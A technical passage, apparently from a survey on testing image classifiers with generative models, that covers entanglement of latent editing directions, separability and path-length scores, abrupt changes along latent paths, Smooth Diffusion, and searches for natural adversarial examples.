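Projection removed about two thirds of the unwanted change in gender and age, but also 31% of the effect on glasses. If the linear model were exact, gender and age would not have changed at all, so the remaining change is a measure of its error. For PGGAN, the balanced direction is a better choice than the projected one because it affected glasses more and gender and age slightly less.

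Doubinsky and colleagues also found that the balanced directions were nearly at right angles to each other, although their method did not require this. That helps to explain why projection often works. However, Chen and colleagues report that directions at right angles are often still entangled. This can happen when two attributes are related along a curve that a flat boundary does not capture.

Pourramezan Fard and colleagues subtract the unwanted attribute differently. To make a face angry without making it more masculine, they add a multiple of the average code for angry faces and subtract half of the average code for men. This greatly reduced the link between anger and masculinity. In another test, they made faces more masculine while subtracting anger, but the faces still became older, so correcting for one unwanted attribute did not correct for another.

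In the same study, raising the weight on the average angry code from 2 to 3 increased the share of happy faces that became angry from 38% to 81%. But the share of edited faces that a face-matching program still accepted as the same person fell from 99% to 57%. An edit of that strength is useless for testing face recognition, because a failure to recognise the person may be correct.

### Generating the missing combinations

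SC2GAN, by Chen and colleagues, keeps the fitting procedure but changes the codes it uses. It first fits an ordinary, entangled direction, such as one for age, and then applies it to only some of StyleGAN2's 18 layers. Different layers control features of different sizes, so this can often make a face older without adding glasses, producing an image with a rare combination of attributes.

This image uses a separate code for each layer, so its codes lie in $\mathcal{W}+$. An optimiser searches for a single code in $\mathcal{W}$ that reproduces the image. The program then adds many such codes to the original sample and refits the direction. The new direction applies to all layers at once, which matters for global attributes such as age. When the researchers aged a child by editing only selected layers, the picture lacked the sagging cheeks and drooping eyelids that the corrected direction produced.

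To measure the improvement, they started from codes near the boundary of an attribute and took nine equal steps along the direction. At each step they recorded the change in the target attribute's score and the average change in the other scores. They divided each change by the usual spread of that score among generated faces, so that attributes with different scales count equally. They then grouped the results by the size of the target change, up to two standard deviations, because a direction that barely changes anything would otherwise look perfectly disentangled. For the same change in the target attribute, the corrected directions changed the other attributes much less, for all the attributes they tested and for both ways of fitting the direction.

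The same kind of attribute classifier labels the codes and judges the result, which is the weak point. If it labels people as older because they wear glasses, both the direction and its evaluation contain that error. Doubinsky and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study. The edited pictures in both papers support the numbers, but neither paper relies on human raters to score the unwanted changes.

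### A single score for a latent space

Before fitting any directions, a tester may want to compare generators using two scores devised by Karras and colleagues. Perceptual path length measures how abruptly images change along a path through the latent space, and linear separability measures how well flat boundaries sort the latent codes by attribute.

To compute linear separability, they generated 200,000 faces and labelled them with attribute classifiers for 40 attributes. For each attribute they discarded the half with the least confident labels and fitted a linear SVM to the remaining 100,000 codes. They then calculated the conditional entropy $H(Y_i\mid X_i)$, the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y_i$ of attribute $i$ once we know on which side of the boundary $X_i$ the code lies. The score combines all attributes:

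$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i\mid X_i)\Big)$$

A perfect score is 1, which means that every boundary predicts its label without error. On FFHQ the results were:

| Generator | Space | Separability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 10.78 |
| Traditional with an 8-layer mapping network | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 170.29 |
| Traditional with an 8-layer mapping network | $\mathcal{W}$ | 6.52 |
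| StyleGAN with a 1-layer mapping network | $\mathcal{W}$ | 6.81 |
| StyleGAN with an 8-layer mapping network | $\mathcal{W}$ | 3.79 |

The exponential exaggerates the differences. Scores of 10.78 and 3.79 correspond to average entropies of 0.059 and 0.033 per attribute, while a label equally likely to be yes or no would have an entropy of 0.69. The table still supports editing in $\mathcal{W}$. It also shows that adding a mapping network makes the original space $\mathcal{Z}$ much worse, presumably because the network can undo almost any distortion.

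A good separability score does not rule out entanglement. If every old face in the sample wore glasses and no young face did, one boundary would sort the codes perfectly by both attributes. Both entropies would be zero, but an edit along the boundary's normal could not change one attribute without the other. The score measures whether each attribute has a usable direction, but not what else changes along that direction, which a tester also needs to know.

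### What entanglement does to a test

An edit meant to add a smile can change other attributes too, so if the target classifier then fails, the smile may not be the cause. Doubinsky and colleagues measured the InterFaceGAN smile direction in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$, the space that is supposed to be the least entangled. It raised the smile score by 0.22, but also lowered the "male" score by 0.14 and raised the glasses score by 0.09. Their balanced direction raised the smile score by the same amount and reduced the other two changes to 0.06 and 0.05. The InterFaceGAN direction for making a face more masculine lowered the smile score by 0.22, as much as the smile direction raised it.

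A latent space that is better on average can still be worse for the edit a tester needs. For smiles, $\mathcal{W}$ was worse than $\mathcal{Z}$. In $\mathcal{Z}$, the smile direction changed the smile score by 0.15 and the three other scores by an average of 0.04. In $\mathcal{W}$, it changed the smile score by 0.22 and the others by an average of 0.09.

Misattribution matters most when someone acts on the result. If apparent age causes the failures, collecting more smiling photographs for training will not help much. A tester can also miss a real weakness. Suppose smiling makes a face harder for the classifier to recognise and a brighter picture makes it easier. An edit that adds both may cause no failures, and the tester would wrongly conclude that smiles are harmless.

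The diagnostic is to score every other attribute before and after the edit. For attribute $k$ and $n$ edited images, the average change is

$$\Delta_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s_k\big(G(z_i+\lambda d)\big)-s_k\big(G(z_i)\big)\Big]$$

An average can hide changes that cancel out. If an edit makes half of the faces score 0.3 older and the other half 0.3 younger, the average change $\Delta_k$ is zero although every face has changed. The tester should also average the absolute changes, as Chen and colleagues do, and keep each image's scores.

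The tester can use these scores to group the failures by whether another attribute also changed. In the earlier example, adding a smile caused 120 failures among 900 reconstructions the classifier had got right. Suppose that some other score changed by more than 0.1 in 300 of the 900 pictures, and that these include 90 of the failures. The failure rate is then 30% in this group and 5% in the other 600 pictures, so most of the apparent effect of smiling probably comes from something else. This is evidence but not proof, because the groups may also differ in other ways (perhaps older people are more common in one of them). A more direct check is to make the unwanted change alone. If the smile edit lowers the "male" score by 0.14, the tester can lower it by the same amount without adding a smile and count how many of the same faces fail.

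Attribute scores cover only the attributes on the list. A classifier trained on glasses, gender, smile and age would miss the darkening that Chen and colleagues observed, yet a change in lighting can easily affect a target classifier. Average brightness and contrast should therefore be measured too, and they take very little computation. A face-recognition test should also measure how similar the original and edited faces are according to a recognition network other than the one being tested, because the person could become harder to recognise even if every score for the unwanted attributes looked fine. Doubinsky and colleagues found that balanced sampling raised this similarity from 0.59 to 0.77 for the glasses edit in PGGAN but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.63 in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$. They think the drop is due to a stronger edit, which sometimes produced sunglasses that hid the eyes.

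Doubinsky and colleagues and Chen and colleagues worked with GANs, so their figures do not apply to diffusion models or text-driven editors. The diagnostic still works on those systems because it needs only the pictures before and after the edit. It may matter even more for them, since a tester who edits by prompt has no direction to inspect, and the photographs these models were trained on very likely include more old people with glasses than without.

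## Why a small parameter change can change the image abruptly

Even an editing direction that changes only the smile can be hard to use, because equal steps along it may have very unequal effects. Over ten equal steps, a face might look the same for six, smile broadly at the seventh and hardly change after that. A search that tries only these ten steps never produces a slight smile, so if the classifier fails at the seventh, the tester can't tell whether a slight smile would have been enough to cause the failure.

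### How far the image moves for a given latent step

Take a code $z$, an editing direction $d$ of length 1 and a step of length $\lambda$. If the step is small enough, the generator is nearly linear over it, so the image changes by about $\lambda Jd$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives from the section on the manifold hypothesis. The size of the change is

$$\|G(z+\lambda d)-G(z)\|\;\approx\;\lambda\,\|Jd\|\;=\;\lambda\sqrt{d^{\top}J^{\top}J\,d}$$

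The matrix $J^{\top}J$ therefore determines how strongly the image responds to each latent direction. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$, the image changes at a rate of $\sqrt{\mu}$ per unit of latent distance. SeFa uses the same calculation for a single layer. The rate is the same in every direction only if $J^{\top}J$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which ordinary training does not enforce.

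Suppose that a code has two numbers and that at some photograph

$$J^{\top}J=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

A step of 0.1 along the first number changes the image by 1, and the same step along the second changes it by 0.01. The bound $\|w\|\le 0.1$ allows both steps, so it is a poor limit on how different the picture looks. To keep every change within 0.01, the tester would have to shrink the bound to 0.001, and the second number could then change the image by only 0.0001. Rescaling the two numbers would solve the problem for this photograph but not for others, because $J$ depends on $z$.

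*Semantic and Geometric Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space* (Shukor, Yao and colleagues, 2021) tested how well latent distance matches visible difference. The researchers took random triplets of celebrity portraits and asked which of two faces was closer to a third. The distance between StyleGAN2 codes in $\mathcal{W}+$ agreed with a perceptual distance, computed from the features of a pretrained network, on 58% of the triplets, against 50% for guessing. They then trained an invertible network to map the codes to a new space, and agreement rose to 83%. That figure slightly overstates the improvement because the network was trained to match a perceptual distance of the same kind. The triplets also compare different people, so the results are weaker evidence about small edits to one face. Still, 58% is close enough to chance to be a good reason not to call an attack small just because its latent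 step was short.

The rate also varies from place to place along a single direction. A generator with one number as its code and one number as its image shows how extreme this can be. Let $g(z)=\tanh(20z)$, which is close to −1 for most negative codes and close to 1 for most positive ones:

| Step of 0.1 | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| from −0.05 to 0.05 | 1.52 |
| from 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.23 |
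| from 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.005 |
| from 0.5 to 0.6 | less than 0.00000001 |

The local rule is accurate only for steps much shorter than the width of the cliff. The slope at 0 is 20, so the rule predicts a change of 2 for the first step in the table, where the true change is 1.52. For a step of 0.01 across zero, it predicts 0.200, and the true change is 0.199. At $z=-0.5$ the slope is about 0.00000016, so the rule predicts almost no change, yet a step of length 1 from there takes the output across its whole range. A tester who measures the slope only at the original photograph cannot detect a cliff further along the path.

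### Separate groups of images force a generator to be steep

Some steepness is unavoidable if the training images fall into separate groups. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) use birds and cats as an example in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*. If a picture of a bird can't turn continuously into a picture of a cat without becoming something that is neither, then birds and cats are on separate pieces of the image manifold. The usual latent space is connected, meaning that a path joins any two codes. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so a continuous generator that makes both birds and cats must also make images in between.

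In their smallest example, real data takes only two values, −2 and 2, and codes are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A perfect generator would jump from one value to the other, but a continuous one has to pass through everything between them. If it climbs from −2 to 2 over a stretch of codes of width $s$, a share $s/2$ of its outputs lies between the two values, and its average slope there is $4/s$. To keep that share below 1%, the stretch must be narrower than 0.02 and the average slope steeper than 200. Training penalises unrealistic images, so it pushes the generator towards a steep slope, where a small change in the code causes a large change in the output.

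Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, prove a version of this for codes from a normal distribution with any number of dimensions. Let $D$ be the distance between two groups of images that the generator produces equally often. Let $L$ be an upper limit on its slope, so that no latent step changes the image by more than $L$ times the step's length. The share $\alpha$ of generated images that belong to one of the groups must satisfy

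$$\alpha+\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\;e^{-\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)\right)^2/2}\;\le\;1$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable. The reasoning is that crossing a gap of $D$ takes a latent distance of at least $D/L$, so a strip at least this wide separates the codes of the two groups. The second term is a lower limit on the share of random codes that fall in the strip. If $D/L$ is 0.1, at least 4% of the images are in the gap. Reducing this to 1% requires a slope of about 40 times $D$. With more than two groups there are more borders, and for a fixed slope the share of good images falls towards zero as the number of groups grows.

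The argument assumes only that the generator is continuous and the set of codes is connected, so it also applies to diffusion models with a deterministic sampler such as DDIM. The problem can be avoided if the generator leaves out some groups, which a tester would not want, or if different groups have separate networks or separate regions of codes. Training one generator per class, as Stutz and colleagues did, removes the borders between classes, but borders within a class can remain. Tanielian and colleagues found that the worst pictures of bubbles from BigGAN, a GAN that takes a class label, came mostly from the steepest parts of the latent space.

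The steepest codes also produced bad images in simpler datasets, including digits that looked like both a 0 and a 6 and shoes with impossible shapes. A semantic attack whose search stops in such a steep region is therefore likely to return an image without a clear correct label.

For the same reason, some attributes will probably change more abruptly than others. Photographs show smiles of every width, so a direction that widens a smile can in principle pass through only realistic faces. Hardly any photographs show half-formed glasses, so a direction that adds glasses probably has to cross a gap between realistic faces, making the glasses appear suddenly.

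In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) examined two-dimensional slices of the starting noise of a diffusion model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They estimated how fast the image changes at each point by comparing the generated images' features in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The slices contained regions where the image changed gently, separated by fractal borders. Within a region, a straight line between two points was close to the smoothest path. At a border, the ratio of image change to noise change diverged. A network that runs for a fixed number of steps can't have an infinite slope, so the change was probably too sudden for the measurement to resolve.

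### Codes unlike those used in training

An image can also change abruptly because the edit has moved the code to a region where the generator was not trained. For codes of 512 independent standard normal numbers, the average squared length is 512, so a typical code has length $\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6$, and the standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes such codes as lying in a thin shell, whose thickness stays about the same however many dimensions there are.

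The midpoint of a straight line between two ordinary codes is their average, $(z_1+z_2)/2$. Each of its numbers has a variance of ½ instead of 1, so its length is about $\sqrt{256}=16$. That is more than nine standard deviations below the typical length, so the generator will almost never have received such a code in training.

Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, follows an arc of the shell instead of cutting through its interior:

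$$z(t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\theta$ is the angle between the two codes. Two independent codes with this many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the midpoint is close to $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$, which has the correct length of 22.6. In *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025), an automatic score for how real the images looked rose from 0.39 with straight lines to 0.70 with slerp. The comparison used Stable Diffusion on only four pairs of images, but an improvement is what we would expect from the geometry.

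Slerp corrects only the length of the code. An arc that stays on the shell can still cross a border between groups of images, and a code of the correct length can still be atypical. For example, if a tester moves a code by 10 along one direction and scales it back to length 22.6, its component along that direction is then about 9, whereas in random codes this component has a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the component between about -3 and 3 is a better safeguard than correcting the length.

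The calculation also assumes that both ends of the path are typical noise, but codes recovered from photographs may not be. To test this, *There and Back Again* (2024) compared interpolation between true noise codes with interpolation between codes DDIM inversion recovered from the generated images. The recovered codes gave worse images, with less variety towards the middle of the path. Replacing the first few inversion steps with the ordinary addition of random noise made the codes easier to edit.

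*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) uses interpolation to test inversion methods. It generates an image from a known noise code, inverts the image to estimate that code, and generates another image from a point between the known code and the estimate. If the estimate is a legitimate code, the point between should be one too. Fixed-point methods reconstructed the images well but did badly on this test, while DDIM inversion did the opposite. A tester who chooses an inversion method by reconstruction error alone may therefore choose one whose codes respond badly to small edits.

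### Perceptual path length

Karras and colleagues compute perceptual path length, their other score for comparing generators, along paths between two random codes. The program picks a random point on the path, generates an image there and another one a tiny step $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ further on, and measures the perceptual distance $\Delta$ between them:

$$l_{\mathcal{Z}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\Delta\Big(G\big(\text{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t)\big),\;G\big(\text{slerp}(z_1,z_2;t+\varepsilon)\big)\Big)\right]$$

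The average covers 100,000 samples, with each picture cropped to the face. In $\mathcal{W}$, the path is a straight line instead of an arc because the codes have no fixed length. Here $\Delta$ is a squared distance between network features, so dividing it by $\varepsilon^2$ gives the square of the rate of change. The measure is thus $d^{\top}J^{\top}Jd$ from the local rule, averaged over many paths, with perceptual features in place of pixels and the path's velocity in place of $d$.

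Squaring the slope gives steep sections much more weight in the average. As $z$ goes from −1 to 1, $\tanh(20z)$ covers almost exactly the same range as a straight line of slope 1, but its average squared slope is 13.3, compared with 1 for the line.

For generators trained on the FFHQ faces, the results were as follows (lower is smoother):

| Generator | Space | Whole path | Ends of the path only |
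|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 412.0 | 415.3 |
| Traditional with an 8-layer mapping network | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 896.2 | 902.0 |
| Traditional with an 8-layer mapping network | $\mathcal{W}$ | 324.5 | 212.2 |
| StyleGAN without a mapping network | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 283.5 | 285.5 |
| StyleGAN with an 8-layer mapping network | $\mathcal{W}$ | 234.0 | 195.9 |

Images change more evenly as one moves through StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ than through the traditional $\mathcal{Z}$, but $\mathcal{W}$ is only part of the reason. Without the random noise that StyleGAN adds at every layer, its path length in $\mathcal{W}$ was 446.2, slightly worse (higher) than the traditional generator's. The noise probably helps because the code no longer has to specify where each hair goes.

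The last column shows the effect of moving in a straight line between legitimate codes. In $\mathcal{Z}$, the arc passes only through typical codes, and its middle is no rougher than its ends. A straight line in $\mathcal{W}$ can pass through codes that the mapping network never produces, and the average roughness over the whole path is 19% higher than at the ends for StyleGAN and 53% higher for the traditional generator.

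A low path length does not guarantee a useful generator, since one that always returned the same face would score 0. The score is also an average over random pairs of codes, so it can be low even if the image changes abruptly along the direction a tester plans to use.

### Smooth Diffusion

In *Smooth Diffusion*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) moved between the noise codes of two photographs in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the images changed suddenly and sometimes contained things that neither photograph showed, such as patches of grass. They tried to train a text-to-image model so that a change of fixed size in the noise would produce a change of fixed size in the image, anywhere in the latent space.

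The difficulty is that each training step covers a single noise level, never the whole chain of denoising steps. Guo and colleagues therefore made the same demand at each noise level separately. Let $\hat x$ be the network's estimate of the clean image, $J_\epsilon$ the derivatives of $\hat x$ with respect to the noise $\epsilon$, and $u$ a random image of length 1. They added this penalty to the usual loss:

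$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\big\|J_\epsilon^{\top}u\big\|-a\right)^2\right]$$

The product $J_\epsilon^{\top}u$ describes how sensitive one random combination of pixel values (or, in Stable Diffusion, values of the compressed VAE code) is to the noise. A single backward pass computes it, because it equals the gradient of $\hat x\cdot u$ with respect to $\epsilon$. The target $a$ is a running average of this sensitivity during training, so the penalty discourages departures from the average rate without setting the rate itself. In high dimensions, the penalty is lowest when $J_\epsilon$ is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Then $J_\epsilon^{\top}J_\epsilon$ is a multiple of the identity, and every small step of a given length changes the output by the same amount. Guo and colleagues argue that if the output changes smoothly at every noise level,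 the output of the whole chain should too, but they present this as an intuition, not a proof.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additional weights, for 30,000 iterations on 625,000 captioned images. They left the VAE and the text encoder unchanged.

To measure smoothness, they drew 500 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, they sampled two noise codes and mixed them in nine proportions from 0.1 to 0.9, then generated 11 images from the two original codes and the nine mixtures. They computed the standard deviation of the ten pixel distances between neighbouring images. The average over all captions is the interpolation standard deviation (ISTD), which is zero if every step changes the picture by the same amount.

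| Model | ISTD | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 38.63 | 12.70 | 31.46 |
| Smooth Diffusion, penalty weight 0.1 | 24.23 | 12.15 | 31.56 |
| Smooth Diffusion, penalty weight 1 (default) | 16.54 | 12.10 | 31.54 |
| Smooth Diffusion, penalty weight 10 | 11.51 | 17.44 | 31.41 |
| Smooth Diffusion, retraining the full denoising network | 11.52 | 27.27 | 28.86 |

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and higher is better. For the other two columns, lower is better. At the default weight, ISTD fell by 57% and image quality improved slightly. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training on attractive pictures, since the comparison has no version with the same training but without the penalty.

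ISTD could exaggerate the gain, because a standard deviation shrinks when all the distances shrink. A model whose images changed half as much at every step would have half the ISTD, even though its changes were no more even. Dividing by the average distance would remove this effect. Pixel distance is also a crude measure, because moving a textured background slightly can count for more than closing somebody's eyes. The pictures Guo and colleagues show do support the claim of smoother transitions.

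Smoothness also made photographs easier to invert. On 500 photographs, DDIM inversion had a PSNR of 13.97 with Stable Diffusion and 16.17 with Smooth Diffusion, and LPIPS fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This is expected, because DDIM inversion relies on the noise estimate hardly changing from one step to the next. With null-text inversion, which optimises an additional text input at every step, PSNR rose only from 25.63 to 25.74. Little improvement was possible there, since the VAE alone reaches 25.98.

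The study's editing results are the most relevant to a tester. After a small change to the prompt, Stable Diffusion also altered the style of a cake, the shape of a banana and a girl's haircut. Smooth Diffusion preserved these better. The study gives these results only as pictures, without a count of how often such changes happen.

### What smoothing costs

The table above shows that too much smoothness makes the images worse. With a penalty weight of 10, ISTD fell further but the FID rose to 17.44, and retraining the full denoising network made the images far worse. The argument about separate groups is one possible explanation. A generator with the same slope everywhere cannot change its output faster in the gaps between groups, so it must either produce more images that belong to no group or leave some groups out.

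GANs show a similar conflict. During StyleGAN's training, the perceptual path length slowly rose while the FID continued to improve, and Karras and colleagues leave open whether this can be avoided. A developer who chooses the version with the best FID may therefore get one that is slightly harder to edit.

Another way to get smoother behaviour is to stay close to the average code $\bar w$. This method, called truncation, replaces a code $w$ with

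$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

where $\psi$ is less than 1. The average quality of the images improves, but they become less varied, and at $\psi=0$ every code gives the same average face. With $\psi=0.7$, a code keeps 70% of whatever made it unusual. For a photograph of a real person, that can mean a different person, and the loss is greatest for the faces that differ most from the average.

Tanielian and colleagues instead discarded the images with the steepest codes. For a GAN trained on MNIST, removing the steepest 20% raised the share of generated digits that resembled real ones from 91.2% to 93.3%, but lowered the share of real digits that the generator could imitate from 93.7% to 91.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, the first share rose from 86.3% to 89.8% and the second fell from 88.2% to 84.9%. These losses are small, but the missing images are not a random selection. A tester who accepts only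 smooth edits should count the photographs and attributes this excludes, just as they would count the reconstructions that fail the control run.

### Diffusion and flow models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have this problem. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) describe sudden changes during editing as a persistent fault of latent diffusion models in *Geometric Decoupling*. They followed slerp paths between pairs of noise codes, once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts that had led to structurally faulty images. The paths for the latter prompts were less direct and contained occasional very large steps. If this also holds for edits, pushing an image towards an unusual combination of attributes makes an abrupt change more likely, and testers often want such combinations.

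Flow matching alone does not remove the problem. In *Latent Iterative Refinement Flow* (2025), a plain flow model trained on a small set of faces divided its latent space into basins. All the codes in a basin led to nearly the same training photograph, so moving within the basin hardly changed the picture, but crossing into the next one replaced it with another. This is an extreme case, since a model with so few training images can memorise them. *Representation Learning via Composite Subspace Flow Matching* (2026) found abrupt jumps in a standard flow model with a code of 128 numbers, even when interpolating with slerp. Its own method gave continuous transitions only in a version that ends part of the process early. Without this truncation, the textures were good but the shapes still changed suddenly.

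Some of these methods clearly make transitions smoother on the images they show. But the studies measure smoothness in different ways, so they provide no figure for a 2026 model that can be compared with Stable Diffusion 1.5's 38.63. Diffusion autoencoders are smoother than plain DDIM, but *DiffMorpher* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that they still produce abrupt changes. A tester should assume that any of these models may change the image abruptly until a measurement on the chosen direction shows otherwise.

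### Sweeping a direction before searching it

To find abrupt changes, the tester moves the code along the editing direction in equal steps, generates an image at each step, and records the perceptual distance between neighbouring images. All other random inputs must stay fixed. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) used 200 steps between two noise codes of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, as a compromise between detail and computing time. For a first test of one direction, 20 steps will often show where the image changes most abruptly.

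LPIPS behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so its square root, which halves when the step halves, is easier to work with. Suppose that ten steps along a smile direction give square roots of about 0.05, except for the fifth, which gives 0.31. The mean is only 0.076, but the maximum is six times the typical step, which is a warning sign of an abrupt change. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) summarises evenness by the standard deviation of LPIPS between neighbouring images, while Liang and colleagues report the largest step and the value that only 5% of steps exceed. Liang and colleagues' measures are better for finding a single jump.

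Liang and colleagues also divide the total length of the path by the distance between its ends. This ratio, the tortuosity, detects changes that later reverse, such as a face that briefly acquires a hat. It misses an abrupt change that doesn't reverse, so a tester needs both kinds of measure. For example, the output of $\tanh(20z)$ only rises, so its tortuosity is 1, although two of the 20 steps between −1 and 1 account for 96% of the change.

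A large change in the image over one step may be steep but continuous or a real jump, and the tester can tell which by halving the step repeatedly. If halving the fifth step gives two changes of about 0.16 each, the image is changing quickly but gradually, and smaller steps will produce the missing intermediate smiles. If it gives changes of 0.02 and 0.30, and the larger one stays nearly as large at the next halving, no step size will produce the images in between. The tester should look at the images on either side of a jump, because a jump seldom changes only the intended attribute.

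Other signs are easy to check at the same time:

- Something appears in the middle of the sweep that neither end contains.
- The score for the intended attribute stays flat and then leaps, or another attribute's score leaps with it.
- The code's length, or its component along the direction, has left the range found in random codes.
- The classifier's answer changes in the same step as the jump. The failure then belongs to a new picture and says little about a slightly stronger smile.

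After the sweep, the tester can set the length of each search step by how much the image changes. If the target for the square root of LPIPS is 0.05 and the last step produced 0.15, the next step should be a third as long. If a step overshoots badly, the program should discard it and try a shorter one from the previous code. In the $\tanh$ example, changing the output by 0.2 requires a latent step of about 0.010 in the middle and 0.030 between outputs of 0.7 and 0.9. A fixed step of 0.1 would skip nearly all of these changes. Where the image barely changes, the rule can produce very large steps, so it also needs an upper limit. Otherwise, the search may skip an abrupt change without detecting it.

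For a search over several attributes at once, the tester can estimate the relevant part of $J^{\top}J$ with the finite-difference method that Liang and colleagues use. With five editing directions $d_1,\dots,d_5$, this takes one image for the current code and one more for a tiny step along each direction:

$$J d_i\approx\frac{G(z+\varepsilon d_i)-G(z)}{\varepsilon},\qquad A_{ij}=(Jd_i)^{\top}(Jd_j)$$

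If $c$ lists the five strengths, the predicted size of the image change is $\sqrt{c^{\top}A\,c}$. Limiting this quantity keeps the visible change roughly constant, which the bound $\|w\|\le\eta$ does not. The estimate holds only near the current code, so the program must recompute it as the search moves. The final check is still the perceptual distance to the original photograph.

Tanielian and colleagues' measure of steepness is useful before editing a photograph. It is the average squared change in the image when small random changes are added to the code, divided by the variance of those random changes. Ten random changes were enough in their experiments. If a photograph's code is much steeper than most random codes, it may be close to a border, or the inversion may have put it somewhere unusual. Trying another inversion method first is easier than explaining a strange failure later.

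If a direction has a real jump, the tester can stop the search before it, or treat the pictures beyond it as a separate test with their own label check. The tester can also create the missing intermediate images with DiffMorpher, which takes two finished pictures, such as a photograph and its edited version, and fits a small set of additional weights to each. It then blends the weights, the noise codes and some of the network's internal features, and spaces the blends so that the picture changes at an even rate. Zhang and colleagues found its transitions much smoother than those of earlier diffusion methods. Because it trains on every pair of pictures, it suits a close study of a few failures better than a search over thousands of photographs.

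## Searching for an edit that changes the classifier's answer

A tester can check whether a smile changes the classifier's answer by trying about twenty images along the smile direction, which cover the whole range. But with ten strengths for each attribute, three attributes give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. Published methods avoid trying every combination by sampling at random or by following the classifier's gradient. Many also let the search change far more than a few attributes, which makes failures easier to find but harder to explain.

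### Random sampling in growing shells

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, look for the image with a changed label whose latent code is closest to the photograph's:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\ \|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x)$$

Here $I$ is an encoder that they trained separately to invert a finished GAN. The search has five steps:

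1. Encode the photograph to get its code, $I(x)$.
2. Draw 5,000 random codes at a distance between 0 and 0.01 from it.
3. Generate an image from each code and ask the classifier for its label.
4. If no label has changed, repeat with distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on outwards.
5. In the first shell that contains a changed label, return the changed code closest to the start.

The search uses only the classifier's labels, so it works in the black-box setting and on models without gradients. Zhao and colleagues applied it to MNIST digits, with a code of 64 numbers and two target classifiers. The average distance to a changed label was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for the neural network LeNet with 98.71% accuracy. With shells 0.01 wide, reaching a distance of 1.61 takes about 800,000 generated images for a single digit. A second version, which starts with a wide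 range and repeatedly tightens it around the closest failure so far, gave similar results about four times faster.

These distances are upper limits, because random steps in 64 dimensions seldom point towards the nearest failure. If the boundary between the two labels were flat in latent space, a search with these settings would typically go about twice the shortest distance to the boundary before a sample crossed it.

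Zhao and colleagues suggest using the latent distance needed to change the label to compare classifiers without labelled data. LeNet needed the longer distance on 78% of the digits, and among 80 other classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to need longer distances. The comparison is most useful when all classifiers are tested with the same generator and photographs, since latent distance is otherwise a poor guide to visible change. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the search continues until the label changes.

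Their second dataset consisted of photographs of churches and towers. To turn "church" into "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and changed a tree into a tower. One can name these changes only after seeing the result, since a random step may change anything the generator controls. The changes may also alter the correct label, because a narrower church with a sharper roof may reasonably count as a tower. The method assumes that short steps preserve the correct label. For comparison, they attacked the digits with FGSM, which takes a single step in the pixels based on the sign of the gradient. In a small pilot study, people judged the latent changes more natural than FGSM's 78% of the time.

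### Gradient descent on attribute values

Joshi and colleagues search over a short list of attribute values $a$, which a Fader Network or AttGAN takes as input together with the photograph. Let $f_t$ be the classifier's score for label $t$ and $y$ the correct label. The search solves

$$\min_a\ \max\Big(0,\ f_y(\tilde x)-\max_{t\neq y}f_t(\tilde x)\Big),\qquad \tilde x=G(x,a)$$

The loss is the lead of the correct label over its closest rival, and it reaches zero when the rival catches up. (The published equation has the two scores the other way round, which would reward correct answers. The published algorithm stops at a loss of zero, so the order above must be the intended one.)

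1. Generate the face with the starting attribute values and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate through the classifier and the generator to find how each attribute value affects the loss.
3. Adjust the values slightly to reduce the loss, keeping each one within a fixed range (−3 to 3 for Fader Networks, −1 to 1 for AttGAN).
4. Generate the face again, and repeat until the label changes or the iterations run out.

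This needs white-box access to the classifier and a generator that is differentiable. The main target was a gender classifier trained on CelebA, with a reported accuracy of 99.7%. Joshi and colleagues attacked it on 500 test faces. As a baseline, they tried ten random settings of the attribute values for each face and kept the most damaging one. The table shows the accuracy that remained, so lower numbers mean more failures:

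| Generator and attributes | Gradient search | Ten random tries |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network: glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network: age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network: nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
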